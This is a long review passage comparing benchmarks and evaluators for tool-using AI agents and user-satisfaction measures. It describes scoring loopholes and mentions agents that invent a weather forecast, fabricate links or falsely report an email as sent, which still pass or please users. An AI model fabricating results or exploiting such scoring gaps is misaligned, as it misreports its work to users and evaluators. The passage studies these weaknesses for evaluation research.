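The verdict depends first on whether the instruction is solvable, meaning that at least one of the available tools could help. It is unsolvable if all the tools are irrelevant or if the user's information is invalid. For an unsolvable instruction, refusing or giving up passes, but a made-up claim of success fails.

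For a solvable instruction, a complete answer passes. An incomplete answer or a refusal fails if the tools returned useful information. Giving up passes only if the agent tried all the APIs extensively and received nothing helpful.

Suppose a user asks whether it will rain in Houston on Saturday. The agent has two weather APIs, and both return the message "server is not available". The instruction counts as solvable because the tools are relevant, although neither works. The verdict then depends on what the agent does:

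| The agent's behaviour | Verdict under the written rules |
|---|---|
| Tries both APIs and tells the user that both services are down | Pass |
| Tries both APIs and gives up | Pass |
| Tries one API and gives up | Fail |
| Tries one API and tells the user that it is down | No rule applies |
| Tries both APIs and invents a forecast | Pass, if read literally |

So an agent that honestly reports an outage passes, provided it was thorough. Shourya and colleagues would label the same conversation negative, because the user still doesn't know whether it will rain.

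The last row is probably an oversight. If the agent has tried every API and none returned anything useful, the rules pass any final answer that "does not resolve the original instruction", honest or not. The rule against made-up success applies only to unsolvable instructions. ChatGPT might still fail the invented forecast, but it might also wrongly accept it as a complete answer.

The second measure, win rate, compares two attempts at the same instruction. A pass beats a fail, and if both attempts have the same verdict, ChatGPT chooses between them by six criteria: how much information the answer contains, whether it truthfully describes what the agent did, how well it explains any failure, how many milestones the agent reached, how many potentially useful APIs it tried, and how few calls it repeated. The honest report should beat the invented forecast on truthfulness and on explaining the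 failure, but could lose on the amount of information.

To check ToolEval, Qin and colleagues had people label attempts at 300 test instructions for each of three methods. ToolEval agreed with them on 87.1% of verdicts about whether an attempt passed and 80.3% of comparisons between two attempts. The first figure is less impressive than it looks because the three methods passed 65% to 71% of the full test. If people passed a similar share, an evaluator that passed everything would have agreed with them about two-thirds of the time. Qin and colleagues also report that human experts often disagreed about which of two attempts was better.

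### Unsolvable instructions and inflated scores

Du, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *AnyTool*, found that an agent could get a high pass rate by choosing useless tools. They give the formula for the pass rate as:

pass rate = (unsolvable + solved) / (unsolvable + solved + unsolved)

If ToolEval considers 40 of 100 instructions unsolvable and the agent solves 20 of the other 60, its pass rate is (40 + 20)/100, or 60%, although it has helped only 20 users. If the agent has to find its own APIs, solvability depends on what it finds, so a poor search makes more instructions count as unsolvable. When Du and colleagues supplied randomly chosen APIs, the pass rate was 99.0%.

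This casts doubt on one of ToolLLM's results. ToolLLaMA did slightly better with five APIs found by a search program (67.3%) than with the APIs for which ChatGPT had written the instructions (66.7%). Qin and colleagues concluded that the program often found better APIs. Du and colleagues repeated the comparison after removing unsolvable instructions by hand and scoring the rest only as solved or unsolved. ToolLLaMA then scored 22.9% with the search program and 25.6% with the original APIs. The revised formula closes the loophole, but it also counts the honest report about the Houston weather as a failure, because the question remains unsolved.

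Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, show how unreliable the verdicts on solvability were. They ran GPT-3.5 on the same 200 instructions three times with single attempts and three times with the search. ToolEval judged 23 to 40 of the instructions unsolvable in the runs with single attempts and 54 to 68 in the runs with the search. It judged 16 to 20 answers solved with single attempts and 17 to 22 with the search, so the answers were about equally good. Yet the pass rate was 31.5% to 37.5% with single attempts and 46.5% to 55.0% with the search. Most of the search's apparent advantage in this experiment came from instructions that ToolEval had judged unsolvable.

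### Why the scores drifted

Guo and colleagues also repeated some of the original experiments on one group of single-tool instructions, with the same models and settings:

| Agent | Pass rate in *ToolLLM* | Pass rate when repeated |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, single attempt | 41.5% | 35.2% |
| GPT-3.5, search | 54.5% | 53.2% |
| ToolLLaMA, single attempt | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| ToolLLaMA, search | 57.0% | 34.0% |

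With the search, ToolLLaMA was slightly ahead of GPT-3.5 in the earlier results but 19 points behind in the later ones, so a developer choosing between the models would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which results they used.

One cause was that calls to many of the APIs failed. Guo and colleagues called all 16,464 and got a successful response from only 7,311, or 44.4%. Another 1,058 refused access, and they classed the remaining 8,095 as unavailable. Of these, 4,247 failed because of errors in ToolBench's processed copies of the documentation, which Guo and colleagues were able to fix. Most of the others failed because of the services themselves: 2,426 could not be reached, 583 no longer existed and 591 had changed their parameters.

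The more tools an instruction needs, the more likely it is that at least one no longer works. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) removed every tool that returned messages such as "404" or "unauthorized" from ToolBench's test set. Of 3,225 tools, 1,067 still worked, but only 212 of the 1,200 test instructions still had all the tools they needed.

### Stored and simulated responses

StableToolBench keeps ToolBench's instructions but places a program between the agent and the APIs. When the agent makes a call, the program first looks for a stored response to exactly the same call. If there is none, it tries the real API. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo makes up a response from the API's documentation and up to five real examples. The program stores the new response, so the next agent to make the same call gets the same result.

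The store held 164,980 responses in February 2024. It covered about 97% of the calls from agents whose earlier runs had helped to fill it, and between 76% and 91% of the calls from newer models. To test the setup, Guo and colleagues disabled half of the working tools. GPT-4's score with the search barely changed, going from 69.7% to 69.9%. Without the stored and simulated responses, scores had fallen sharply.

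Guo and colleagues also fixed the list of solvable instructions in advance. They had three language models judge all 1,100 test instructions and kept the 765 that "more than two" of them, presumably all three, considered solvable. They instructed the models to reject an instruction if it contained invalid information or the agent would need more information from the user. In these no-call cases, a good assistant would, for example, point out an invalid address or ask which restaurant the user means. Removing them makes the scores steadier, but the benchmark can no longer show whether an agent would do either.

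On the remaining instructions, a solved answer earns 1 point, an uncertain one 0.5 and an unsolved one 0. (The paper's text assigns the 0.5 to unsolved answers, which must be a slip.) GPT-4 Turbo replaced GPT-3.5 as the judge, after a comparison with human labels:

| Judgement | Items | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 Turbo correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Is the instruction solvable? | 100 | 65% | 80% |
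| Does the answer solve it? | 50 | 68% | 74% |
| Which of two attempts is better? | 50 | 56% | 78% |

GPT-3.5 did much worse here than in Qin and colleagues' check. GPT-4 Turbo was clearly better at comparing attempts, but it led by only three answers out of 50 at judging whether an answer solves the instruction, the judgment that determines the main score.

Changing the judge can also cause scores to drift. In February 2024, GPT-4 with the search scored 69.7% on StableToolBench and GPT-3.5 scored 68.1%. In May, they scored 58.5% and 63.0%, which put GPT-3.5 ahead. Guo and colleagues had switched the judge to a newer version of GPT-4 Turbo, which probably explains at least part of the change. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same judge.

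### What simulation costs in realism

If the Houston question were part of StableToolBench and neither weather service worked, GPT-4 Turbo would invent a forecast, the agent would pass it on, and the judge would count the question as solved. Guo and colleagues accept this, arguing that a simulated weather service needs to return a reasonable temperature, not the real one. That is fair if the benchmark is meant to test whether an agent can find and call the right API, but it can no longer test whether the agent admits that a service is down.

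The simulation prompt makes errors of any kind unlikely, because GPT-4 Turbo has to leave the error field empty and return something with "practical content", even if the real examples are mostly error messages. The stored responses still include some genuine errors. Three people compared simulated responses with real ones for 70 APIs and often could not tell them apart. But Guo and colleagues had chosen only working APIs, so the comparison provides little evidence about failures.

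Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, directly measured how well language models imitate failed API calls. They asked several models to predict the responses to real calls, and had GPT-4o rate from 1 to 10 how well each prediction fitted the documentation and the request. GPT-4o's own predictions averaged 5.93 for successful calls but only 2.06 for failed ones. Those of o1-preview, a reasoning model, averaged 7.67 and 1.81. A model that has only read the documentation evidently tends to return a plausible result where the real API would reject the call, so an agent's faulty request is likely to go undetected.

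Guo and colleagues then trained a small model, MirrorAPI, on about 95,000 calls and responses, including some 10,000 failed calls. For APIs outside its training data, it scored 6.86 on successful calls and 8.28 on failed ones. However, the failed calls used in training all had missing or incorrect parameters. Guo and colleagues filtered out temporary outages, so MirrorAPI learned to simulate an API's response to a bad request but not an outage.

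### TRAJECT-Bench and tests on live servers

He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *TRAJECT-Bench*, kept the real APIs but went back to reference calls. They selected 1,228 RapidAPI tools in ten areas such as travel, finance and music. They called each with various arguments and discarded those that returned errors. Where several tools did the same job, they kept one so that each task would have a single correct set of calls.

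Each task needs at least three calls, and some need more than ten. In some tasks the calls are independent, and a language model chose the combinations. In others the calls form chains, in which one call's result supplies an argument for the next. He and colleagues combined the tools in these chains by hand, and the model only filled in details such as the name of a city. The model also wrote the requests for both kinds of task, with a simple and a hard version for each set of independent calls. The simple version might ask for hotels sorted by review score, and the hard one for hotels "with good record". The total is 5,870 requests in the paper's table but 5,670 in its text.

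Exact match, the strictest measure, requires the agent to name every tool in the reference and no others. Other measures give credit for each correct tool and check the arguments, and a language model compares the final answer with a reference answer. Claude 4 had an exact match on 85% of the simple requests with independent calls but 45% of the hard ones, and its answer accuracy fell from 91% to 52%. He and colleagues conclude that models struggle to infer which tools an indirect request needs. Hard requests that fit more than one set of tools may also explain some of the drop, since each request has only one reference.

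Discarding faulty tools did not remove every failure. In one published example, the reference includes a request for hotel reviews, and the recorded response is an error message saying that no reviews were found. An agent gets full marks for making this call. The scoring of calls does not cover what the agent should tell the user about the missing reviews.

*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) points out that in the standard test, the agent receives the tool descriptions and predicts all its calls at once. The paper turns the hard requests into an interactive test in which the agent has to search for tools and can react to responses. A correct call returns the recorded response, and any other call returns a general failure message. GPT-5.5 answered 68% of the requests correctly in this test. In one case, it searched once, found only a dictionary, and made up plausible links to the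 learning resources the user had asked for. The failure message always means that the agent's call differs from the reference, so the agent never has to recognise a fault it didn't cause.

Several benchmarks from 2026 use servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) builds 750 tasks from successful runs on 121 live servers. The agents under test receive replayed responses, and the benchmark's developers periodically repeat the original runs on the live servers to detect changes. An agent's score depends on whether it achieves the recorded effects, so it may use any equivalent tool. The final answer does not count, so an agent gets no credit for honestly telling the user that something went wrong. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) runs agents on several versions of 123 servers to test how the agents handle changes in the servers.

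*MCP-Atlas* (2026) still uses live services. Its 1,000 tasks run on 36 production servers with 220 tools, which can return real rate limits and temporary errors. Fixing the server versions and restarting between runs keep conditions similar, but they can't prevent an outside service from failing for one agent and working for the next.

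## Measuring whether the user is satisfied

None of the scores described so far depend on what the user thinks. ToolTalk gives full marks to an agent that makes the right calls and then buries the answer in five paragraphs.

Another line of research judges a conversation by how the user reacts to it. In their review, Braggaar and colleagues treat user experience as separate from task success and usability. They consider it especially important in customer service, where a bad conversation reflects badly on the company. Siro (2022) notes in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* that researchers have usually reserved this kind of evaluation for open-ended chatbots and judged task-oriented systems by whether they completed the task. Siro had film recommendation dialogues rated on six aspects, including task completion, efficiency and interest, and found that these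 ratings revealed details that a single overall rating missed.

### The USS dataset

*Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely used dataset of this kind, User Satisfaction Simulation (USS). It contains 6,800 conversations from five older datasets. Nearly half (3,300) are real customer service chats from a Chinese online shop. The rest come from MultiWOZ and a similar dataset, SGD, and from two collections of conversations about films, ReDial and CCPE. Sun and colleagues first ran an emotion recognition program and discarded every conversation without signs of anger, disgust, fear or sadness.

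Forty annotators then read the conversations and rated the user's satisfaction at each turn, as well as for the conversation as a whole. At least three people rated each conversation, and their agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.574, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance). Adding up the turn ratings from the five sources gives this distribution:

| Rating | What the system did | Turns | Share |
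|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1, very dissatisfied | did not understand or fulfil the request | 167 | 0.2% |
| 2, dissatisfied | understood the request but did not satisfy it in any way | 8,506 | 8.5% |
| 3, normal | partly satisfied the request or explained how to fulfil it | 82,599 | 82.9% |
| 4, satisfied | satisfied the request, but with extra turns or unnecessary information | 7,863 | 7.9% |
| 5, very satisfied | satisfied the request completely and efficiently | 515 | 0.5% |

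USS contains bad conversations, but only about one turn in eleven is rated 1 or 2, even though Sun and colleagues selected for negative emotions. The share ranges from 6% in SGD and MultiWOZ to 22% in CCPE.

The annotators also had to guess from the system's reply how the user would feel, because they rated each turn before reading the user's next message. They saw the text of the conversation but no tool calls. If the system wrote "Your budget meeting is now on Thursday at 3 pm", an annotator would probably give it a 5, even if the system had moved a different event.

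The shortage of dissatisfied turns makes it hard to train and test evaluators. Sun and colleagues trained several models to predict the ratings. They measured how well the models identified dissatisfied turns using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The best model scored 0.27 on CCPE and 0.09 on SGD.

In *CAUSE*, Abolghasemi, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested satisfaction evaluators on data with more dissatisfied users. They had GPT-4 rewrite the system's last reply so that a satisfied user would become dissatisfied, or the other way round, and kept only the rewrites that human annotators confirmed. This raised the number of dissatisfied cases in the MultiWOZ test set from 40 out of 851 to 564 out of 1,394. An evaluator that always answers "satisfied" would score 95% on the original set and 60% on the new one. Models trained on the original,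 unbalanced data did much worse on the new set, while two small open language models given only a few examples held up better. However, GPT-4's deliberately bad replies may be easier to recognise than real ones.

### SPUR

Once the user has replied, an evaluator no longer has to guess. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, developed a method called SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics) that looks for signs of satisfaction in the user's own messages. It starts from conversations with a known label, such as a click on the like or dislike button in Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and has three steps:

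1. **Extracting reasons.** GPT-4 receives a conversation with its label and lists up to three ways in which the user expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It may not cite the click itself as a reason.
2. **Summarising them into rubrics.** GPT-4 condenses the first 100 reasons for satisfaction into a list of up to ten criteria. It then receives this list with the next 100 reasons and revises it, until it has used all of them. The reasons for dissatisfaction go through the same process separately.
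3. **Scoring new conversations.** GPT-4 decides for each of the 20 criteria whether it applies. If it does, GPT-4 gives it 1 to 10 points for its likely effect on the user's overall satisfaction; otherwise it gets 0. The final score is the satisfaction total minus the dissatisfaction total.

The criteria for Bing Copilot include "Gratitude" (the user thanks or compliments the assistant) and "Repetition" (the user makes the same request several times). To see how the scoring works, take two versions of the calendar conversation. In version A, the agent moves the wrong event, as before, and the user replies, "Great, thanks." In version B, the agent asks twice for a time that the user has already given. The user repeats it twice, the second time angrily, and the agent then moves the right meeting. With invented but plausible points, the result might be:

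| Criterion | Version A: wrong event | Version B: right event |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gratitude | 8 | 0 |
| Positive Feedback | 6 | 0 |
| No Frustration | 5 | 0 |
| Task Request | 4 | 4 |
| **Satisfaction total** | **23** | **4** |
| Repetition | 0 | 8 |
| Negative Feedback | 0 | 7 |
| **Dissatisfaction total** | **0** | **15** |
| **Final score** | **+23** | **−11** |

The other 14 criteria get 0 in both versions. SPUR would label version A as satisfied and version B as dissatisfied. Both labels describe the users' moods correctly, but only the user in version B has the calendar they asked for.

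Including the tool calls in the transcript would probably not help much, because Lin and colleagues tell GPT-4 to use the assistant's side of the conversation only as context for the user's messages. The MultiWOZ rubric does have a "False Confirmation" criterion for cases where the assistant misled the user by confirming something false. But GPT-4 can apply it only if the user finds out and mentions the error before the conversation ends.

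Lin and colleagues compared SPUR with other methods when little training data was available: 0.8% of 50,000 Copilot conversations, and 5% of the conversations in three datasets with satisfaction labels. These are the F1 scores, as percentages:

| Method | Copilot | MultiWOZ | SGD | ReDial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SPUR | 75.4 | 59.0 | 72.6 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4 without examples | 68.3 | 53.6 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
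| GPT-4 with two examples | 61.9 | 44.8 | 66.2 | 49.4 |
| ASAP, a model trained on satisfaction labels | 58.4 | 52.5 | 66.3 | 58.3 |
| Linear regression on text embeddings | 73.3 | 29.1 | 39.4 | 33.6 |

SPUR had the best score on all four datasets, but its lead was small on Copilot and SGD. The scores are averages weighted by how common each label is, so they do not show what share of dissatisfied users SPUR found. The criteria learned from Copilot also transferred poorly to the other datasets. Using criteria learned from each dataset instead improved the F1 score by 9% to 21%.

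The labels for the three public datasets need some caution, because Lin and colleagues derived them from ratings of single turns. If a conversation contained both satisfied and dissatisfied turns, they cut it off where the ratings first conflicted and kept the earlier label. A conversation that started well and then went wrong is therefore labelled satisfied, and the part that went wrong is removed. Even so, 45% of the MultiWOZ conversations were labelled dissatisfied, compared with 6% of the turns in USS.

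SPUR works less well for judging individual turns. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) found SPUR's turn-level results disappointing and suggested that a method designed for whole conversations may not suit the task. Researchers still use SPUR for comparison, as in the *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026).

### UXBench and UXBench Pro

Unhappy users rarely click the dislike button. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) searched 40,000 conversations with a Chinese AI assistant for signs of dissatisfaction. They found 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones, but only 199 complaints and 65 clicks on the dislike button. They also counted 756 cases of skimming, in which the user wrote again too soon to have read the reply properly. Lin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Copilot, where users expressed approval more often by clicking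 a button and disapproval more often in words.

UXBench includes a test for evaluators with 1,000 conversations that users liked and 1,000 that they did not. All 26 language models tested overestimated how many conversations users liked. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89% of the good conversations but only 62% of the bad ones. DeepSeek V3 recognised almost all the good ones but only 12% of the bad ones. A model that Hong and colleagues trained on users' feedback recognised 72% of the bad conversations, but it also misclassified 18% of the good ones as bad, compared with 11% for Claude Opus 4.7.

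The follow-up, *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026), has 1,000 test cases selected from about 71,000 conversations in which a user gave explicit negative feedback. In 39.7% of the cases the user tried to rescue the conversation, and in 11.5% the user complained in words. The most common problems were replies that were too long, misunderstood what the user wanted or left the task incomplete. Together these account for 63.8% of the cases, compared with only 6.8% for factual errors.

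Each case comes with a short profile of the user, with details such as age, education and how often they give feedback. The assistant under test writes a new reply, and a specially trained judge compares it with other assistants' replies. A language model also plays the user and continues the conversation. After each reply, it rates progress towards the user's goal from 1 to 5 and decides whether to go on. A conversation counts as resolved if progress reaches 5, and as abandoned if the simulated user leaves early with a rating of 1 or 2.

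| Assistant | Rank according to the judge | Resolved | Abandoned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1 | 37.5% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 2 | 41.4% | 1.9% |
| Hunyuan-3 | 3 | 38.7% | 2.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 34.5% | 2.1% |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 5 | 37.4% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 34.0% | 2.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 7 | 30.7% | 1.9% |

The ranking should be read with caution, because the judge is based on Hunyuan-3 and the first UXBench found that language models tend to favour replies from their own family. The differences between types of failure are more informative. The judge rated 55% of the new replies satisfactory when the original problem was a factual error, but only 33% when it was excessive length and 32% when it was formatting.

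Hong and colleagues also checked the judge against 800 real choices between two replies. It picked the reply the user had preferred 77% of the time, or 82% when it had the user's profile. Human annotators were right 83% of the time and the best general-purpose language model 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even people misjudge another person's preference about one time in six, which limits how accurate we can expect any evaluator of satisfaction to be.

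### What satisfaction adds

These results are a good reason to measure satisfaction alongside tool calls. A program that only compares calls would miss most of the problems in UXBench Pro. An agent can find the right event, change it correctly, and still annoy the user with a long explanation or a cold tone. Repeated requests are the most common sign of dissatisfaction in UXBench, and they can't occur in a benchmark where the user's messages are fixed.

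Measuring satisfaction also doesn't require someone to write down the correct calls for every task, as ToolTalk does. A company can apply SPUR to any conversation its customers have had, including requests no test designer thought of. And users often notice when an agent fails. In the preliminary study for USS, experts attributed 36% of the very dissatisfied conversations to the system not understanding the user's needs, and 43% to the user rejecting its response. In UXBench Pro, the simulated users who abandoned a conversation had made little progress, although they generally found the replies easy enough to read.

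### What the user cannot see

Measuring satisfaction can miss failures because users can judge only what they see, and a wrong tool call is usually hidden from them. Shourya and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes "Email successfully sent" while the email is stuck. The user has no reason to be unhappy, so a method that relies on the user's reaction can't detect the failure. When Shourya and colleagues tested SPUR on such conversations, it recognised almost none of them as failures.

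The same problem affects the 6.8% figure for factual errors in UXBench Pro. Every case began with negative feedback from a user, so the dataset would normally exclude false answers that the user believed. The figure is the share of factual errors among replies that users disliked, so it is a poor measure of how often the assistant was wrong. The high repair rate for factual errors has a similar weakness, because a reply counts as "repaired" if the judge expects the user to like it. The assistants also had no external tools in this test, so it includes no tool calls.

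Satisfaction scores can also penalize an agent that did nothing wrong. If the weather service is down, an honest agent disappoints the user, while one that invents a forecast may satisfy them. A developer who chooses between the two by user satisfaction could easily pick the dishonest one. Users also differ in how often they give feedback. About two-thirds of the users in UXBench Pro rarely or never press the like or dislike button, so clicks mostly represent the remaining third.

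Timing is part of the difficulty, since these methods rate satisfaction during the conversation. The user who wrote "Great, thanks" on Monday will be much less satisfied on Wednesday, after missing the budget meeting. By then the conversation is over, and any complaint will probably be in a new one.

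## What each benchmark covers, side by side

Shourya and colleagues compare TRACE with seven earlier benchmarks. Two of these, ToolAlpaca and MINT, still need a short introduction.

*ToolAlpaca* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) used language models to simulate the user, the assistant and the tools. ChatGPT expanded brief introductions from a public list of APIs into documentation for more than 400 tools. The simulated user wrote a request and supplied any missing details the assistant asked for. Tang and colleagues trained two small models on the resulting 3,938 examples, and GPT-4 judged how well these models handled unfamiliar tools, including some real APIs.

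*MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether agents solve problems better when they can run Python code and get feedback from a user. Its 586 problems come from eight older datasets, mostly in mathematics, programming and question answering. The agent has up to five turns, and in each turn it either runs code or proposes a solution. It can propose up to two solutions, and if the first is wrong, the simulated user replies, "Your answer is wrong." GPT-4 solved 69.5% of the problems, and Claude Instant, the next best, solved 45.9%. In a second version, GPT-4 plays a user who gives hints, which raised the success rates of the 20 models tested by 2 to 17 percentage points.

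Unlike ToolTalk and MTU-Bench, MINT therefore requires the agent to continue from its own mistake after the user has objected. Its scores for GPT-3.5 need some caution, though, because Wang and colleagues left out every problem that GPT-3.5 had finished within two turns. This must lower that model's scores for short conversations and exaggerate how much it gains from longer ones.

The following table covers all eight benchmarks. "Own errors only" means that a tool returns an error only if the agent's call was faulty.

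| Benchmark | What is scored | Several user messages | Tools | User satisfaction | No-call cases | Tool-failure cases | Failing conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank | calls, wording of replies | yes | working code, stored search results | no | no | own errors only | no |
| ToolTalk | calls | yes | simulated, working code | no | some turns | own errors only | no |
| MTU-Bench | calls | in some dialogues | simulated by GPT-4 | no | yes | some | no |
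| ToolLLM | whether the request was fulfilled | no | real APIs | no | by accident | yes, unplanned | no |
| ToolAlpaca | GPT-4's judgement of the attempt | if a detail is missing | mostly simulated by a language model | no | some | none planned | no |
| MINT | whether the solution is correct | yes, as feedback | Python code that really runs | no | no | own errors only | no |
| USS | predicted satisfaction | yes | none | yes | – | – | yes, by rating |
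| TRACE | verdict on the conversation | yes | simulated by a language model | yes | within conversations | within conversations | yes |

Only USS and TRACE contain failing conversations, and they are also the only two evaluator benchmarks in the table. USS can't be used to test whether an evaluator notices a wrong tool call, because Sun and colleagues gave their annotators only the text. Its conversations from the SGD dataset did originally include interactions with services and APIs in 20 domains, according to *From Chatter to Matter* (2023). TRACE is therefore the only one of the eight that combines tool calls with failing conversations.

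The other two kinds of negative case are more common. When GPT-4 turned older dialogues into MTU-Bench, for example, it first sorted each assistant reply into one of five situations. It was not supposed to create a tool call in three of them, which were when the assistant still needed information, could answer from the conversation so far, or was just chatting. MTU-Bench also contains empty results and time-outs, but it does not score what the agent tells the user about them.

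### Do ToolTalk and MTU-Bench contain only successful cases?

Shourya and colleagues write that ToolTalk and MTU-Bench "only contain successful cases", which is true of the reference conversations. Farn and Shin wrote all of ToolTalk's conversations by hand and filled the databases so that the reference calls would return the intended results. Three experts checked every sample in MTU-Bench's test set, and a fourth settled disagreements. Neither benchmark contains a conversation in which the recorded assistant makes a mistake, such as moving the wrong meeting, and the user thanks it.

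The benchmark conversations are successful as written, but an agent can still fail them when tested. GPT-4 failed half of ToolTalk's hard conversations and made at least one error in about 70% of MTU-Bench's normal multi-turn dialogues. A successful conversation can also include obstacles. Some ToolTalk users make a request before giving the necessary details, and some MTU-Bench users want something that no available tool can do. A good agent handles these turns correctly without calling a tool, so the conversation still succeeds.

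Shourya and colleagues need conversations for testing evaluators, so the first meaning is the relevant one here. Their criticism of ToolLLM, ToolAlpaca and MINT is less clear. They write that these benchmarks measure only task completion and do not consider negative cases, but GPT-4's 69.5% completion rate on MINT means that it failed 30.5% of the problems. The benchmarks lack a labelled collection of such failures.

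### Why the published tables disagree

Most papers that introduce a benchmark include a table comparing it with earlier ones. In the tables of *API-Bank*, *ToolTalk* and *MTU-Bench*, the new benchmark is the only one with a tick in every column. The same is true in two later papers, *HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which tests assistants on mobile phones, and *DICE-BENCH* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which tests tool use in group chats. This doesn't make the tables wrong. Their purpose is to show which gap the new benchmark fills, so the authors choose columns that show it, and a cross often means only that an older benchmark lacks the new one's speciality.

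HammerBench's table gives API-Bank a cross in all seven columns. Each column stands for a particular situation, such as a user who changes their mind about an argument or refers to "the time mentioned in the Facebook post" instead of giving the time. The crosses mean that API-Bank doesn't cover these situations, not that it tests nothing of interest. The paper's text describes API-Bank as a high-quality benchmark with multi-turn dialogues.

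The tables also contradict each other on simple facts, such as whether a benchmark is multi-turn:

| Classification in | API-Bank | ToolLLM | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank | multi-turn | multi-turn | multi-turn |
| ToolTalk | multi-turn | single-turn | single-turn |
| MTU-Bench | single- and multi-turn | single-turn | single- and multi-turn |
| HammerBench (text) | multi-turn | single-turn | single-turn |
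| DICE-BENCH | single-round | single-round | single-round |

Papers disagree about which benchmarks are multi-turn mainly because "turn" has several meanings. In ToolLLM, the user writes one instruction and the agent may then make many tool calls. Farn and Shin count user messages, so they don't consider this a dialogue. Li and colleagues probably counted exchanges between the agent and the tools, as MINT does, where running code uses up a turn. ToolAlpaca is a borderline case because the user writes a second message only if the assistant asks for something. Jang and colleagues use "round" for a complete cycle that can include several user messages, so API-Bank can be multi-turn without being multi-round.

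*MTU-Bench* contradicts itself about which benchmarks have tasks with several tools, and a difference in definition doesn't explain it. Its table lists API-Bank and ToolAlpaca as having such tasks, but its text cites both as examples of benchmarks without them.

"Real-world" is just as ambiguous. In the MTU-Bench table, it means the dialogues come from real-world scenarios. ToolLLM gets a cross because ChatGPT invented its requests, although its APIs are real. MTU-Bench gets a tick, although GPT-4 made up its tools' results and some of its dialogues come from the role-played MultiWOZ. Shourya and colleagues instead have a column for real-world APIs and describe TRACE as having "real tools". They took the definitions of 28 of its 30 tools from ToolTalk, where the tools were already simulated, and a language model made up the results. Tang and colleagues also call their APIs "real-world", but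 did not require them to work because they needed only the introductions. ToolLLM is the most realistic of these four for testing how an agent copes with an outage, but MTU-Bench is probably better for testing how it copes with the way people phrase requests.

Papers also give different tool counts for API-Bank: 53, 73, 2,138 and 2,211. The test uses 73 working tools. ChatGPT invented another 2,138 that exist only in the training data, and 2,211 is the sum. Li and colleagues list 2,138 in their own comparison table, which makes API-Bank look much larger than the test agents take. The 53 in ToolTalk's table presumably comes from an earlier version of API-Bank.

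*MTU-Bench* and *DICE-BENCH* both list ToolLLM as having 12,657 examples. *ToolTurns* traces this figure to an early preprint and gives the current figure as 126,486, ten times as many. MTU-Bench's own total fell by about two-thirds between versions.

None of these tables shows all the kinds of negative case a benchmark contains. Shourya and colleagues' table has a single column for negative samples. HammerBench's table has separate columns for two no-call cases, requests with missing details and requests that no tool can fulfil, but none for tools that fail.

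### ToolTurns

Gholami, King and Flanigan's *ToolTurns* combines ToolLLM's wide range of APIs with a user who reacts to the agent. It has 2,620 problems and 1,827 tools, which together offer 11,004 APIs. Every problem starts with a deliberately vague request. In one, the user has heard about a big game and wants to know when it is. The details are in a list that the agent can't see: NBA, Los Angeles, Lakers, October. The agent has 48 APIs to choose from and should first ask which sport and team the user means.

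A language model plays the user. It answers the agent's questions from the hidden list. Once the agent answers the request, the user model writes a follow-up based on the conversation. The conversation ends after two follow-ups. The agent always continues from its own earlier turns, not from a recorded history. Tool results are stored or simulated, as in StableToolBench.

Because the simulated user could make mistakes, a second step checks each message for problems such as repetition or invented facts and rewrites it if necessary. In a trial, this step rewrote 42% of 1,272 messages. In a blind comparison of 120 pairs, people preferred the rewritten message in 63% of cases, which is better than chance, but they preferred the original in more than a third.

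Another language model judges whether the agent fully resolved each of the three requests. A separate quality score combines ratings for consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability. These are the results for five of the nine agents:

| Agent | Requests resolved | All three resolved | First request | Second follow-up | Quality score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.6% | 39.8% | 74.7% | 68.6% | 0.809 |
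| GLM-5.2 | 67.9% | 37.7% | 74.1% | 64.8% | 0.685 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 64.5% | 33.9% | 67.7% | 62.0% | 0.740 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56.3% | 26.0% | 57.6% | 55.5% | 0.817 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2% | 24.9% | 65.2% | 49.0% | 0.693 |

The best agent resolved 69.6% of individual requests and all three requests in about 40% of conversations. If its failures were spread at random, it would have resolved all three in 34% (0.696³), so the failures cluster somewhat in the same conversations. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest quality score of all nine agents but the second-lowest success rate. It made the fewest tool calls and wrote consistent answers, which raises the quality score even if the user doesn't get what they asked for.

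All nine agents did worse on the follow-ups than on the first request. They may lose track as the conversation goes on, but the judge may also score them too low because it receives only the tool results for the current request. If an agent correctly reuses the date of the game it looked up earlier, the judge may mark the date as unsupported. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge this and have not measured how much of the decline it explains.

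The first request is designed as a no-call case, but the scoring may not always penalise an agent that fails to ask for clarification. According to the paper, the judge receives the request and the conversation but not the hidden list, so an agent that assumes "the big game" is a football match and finds a date for it could pass.

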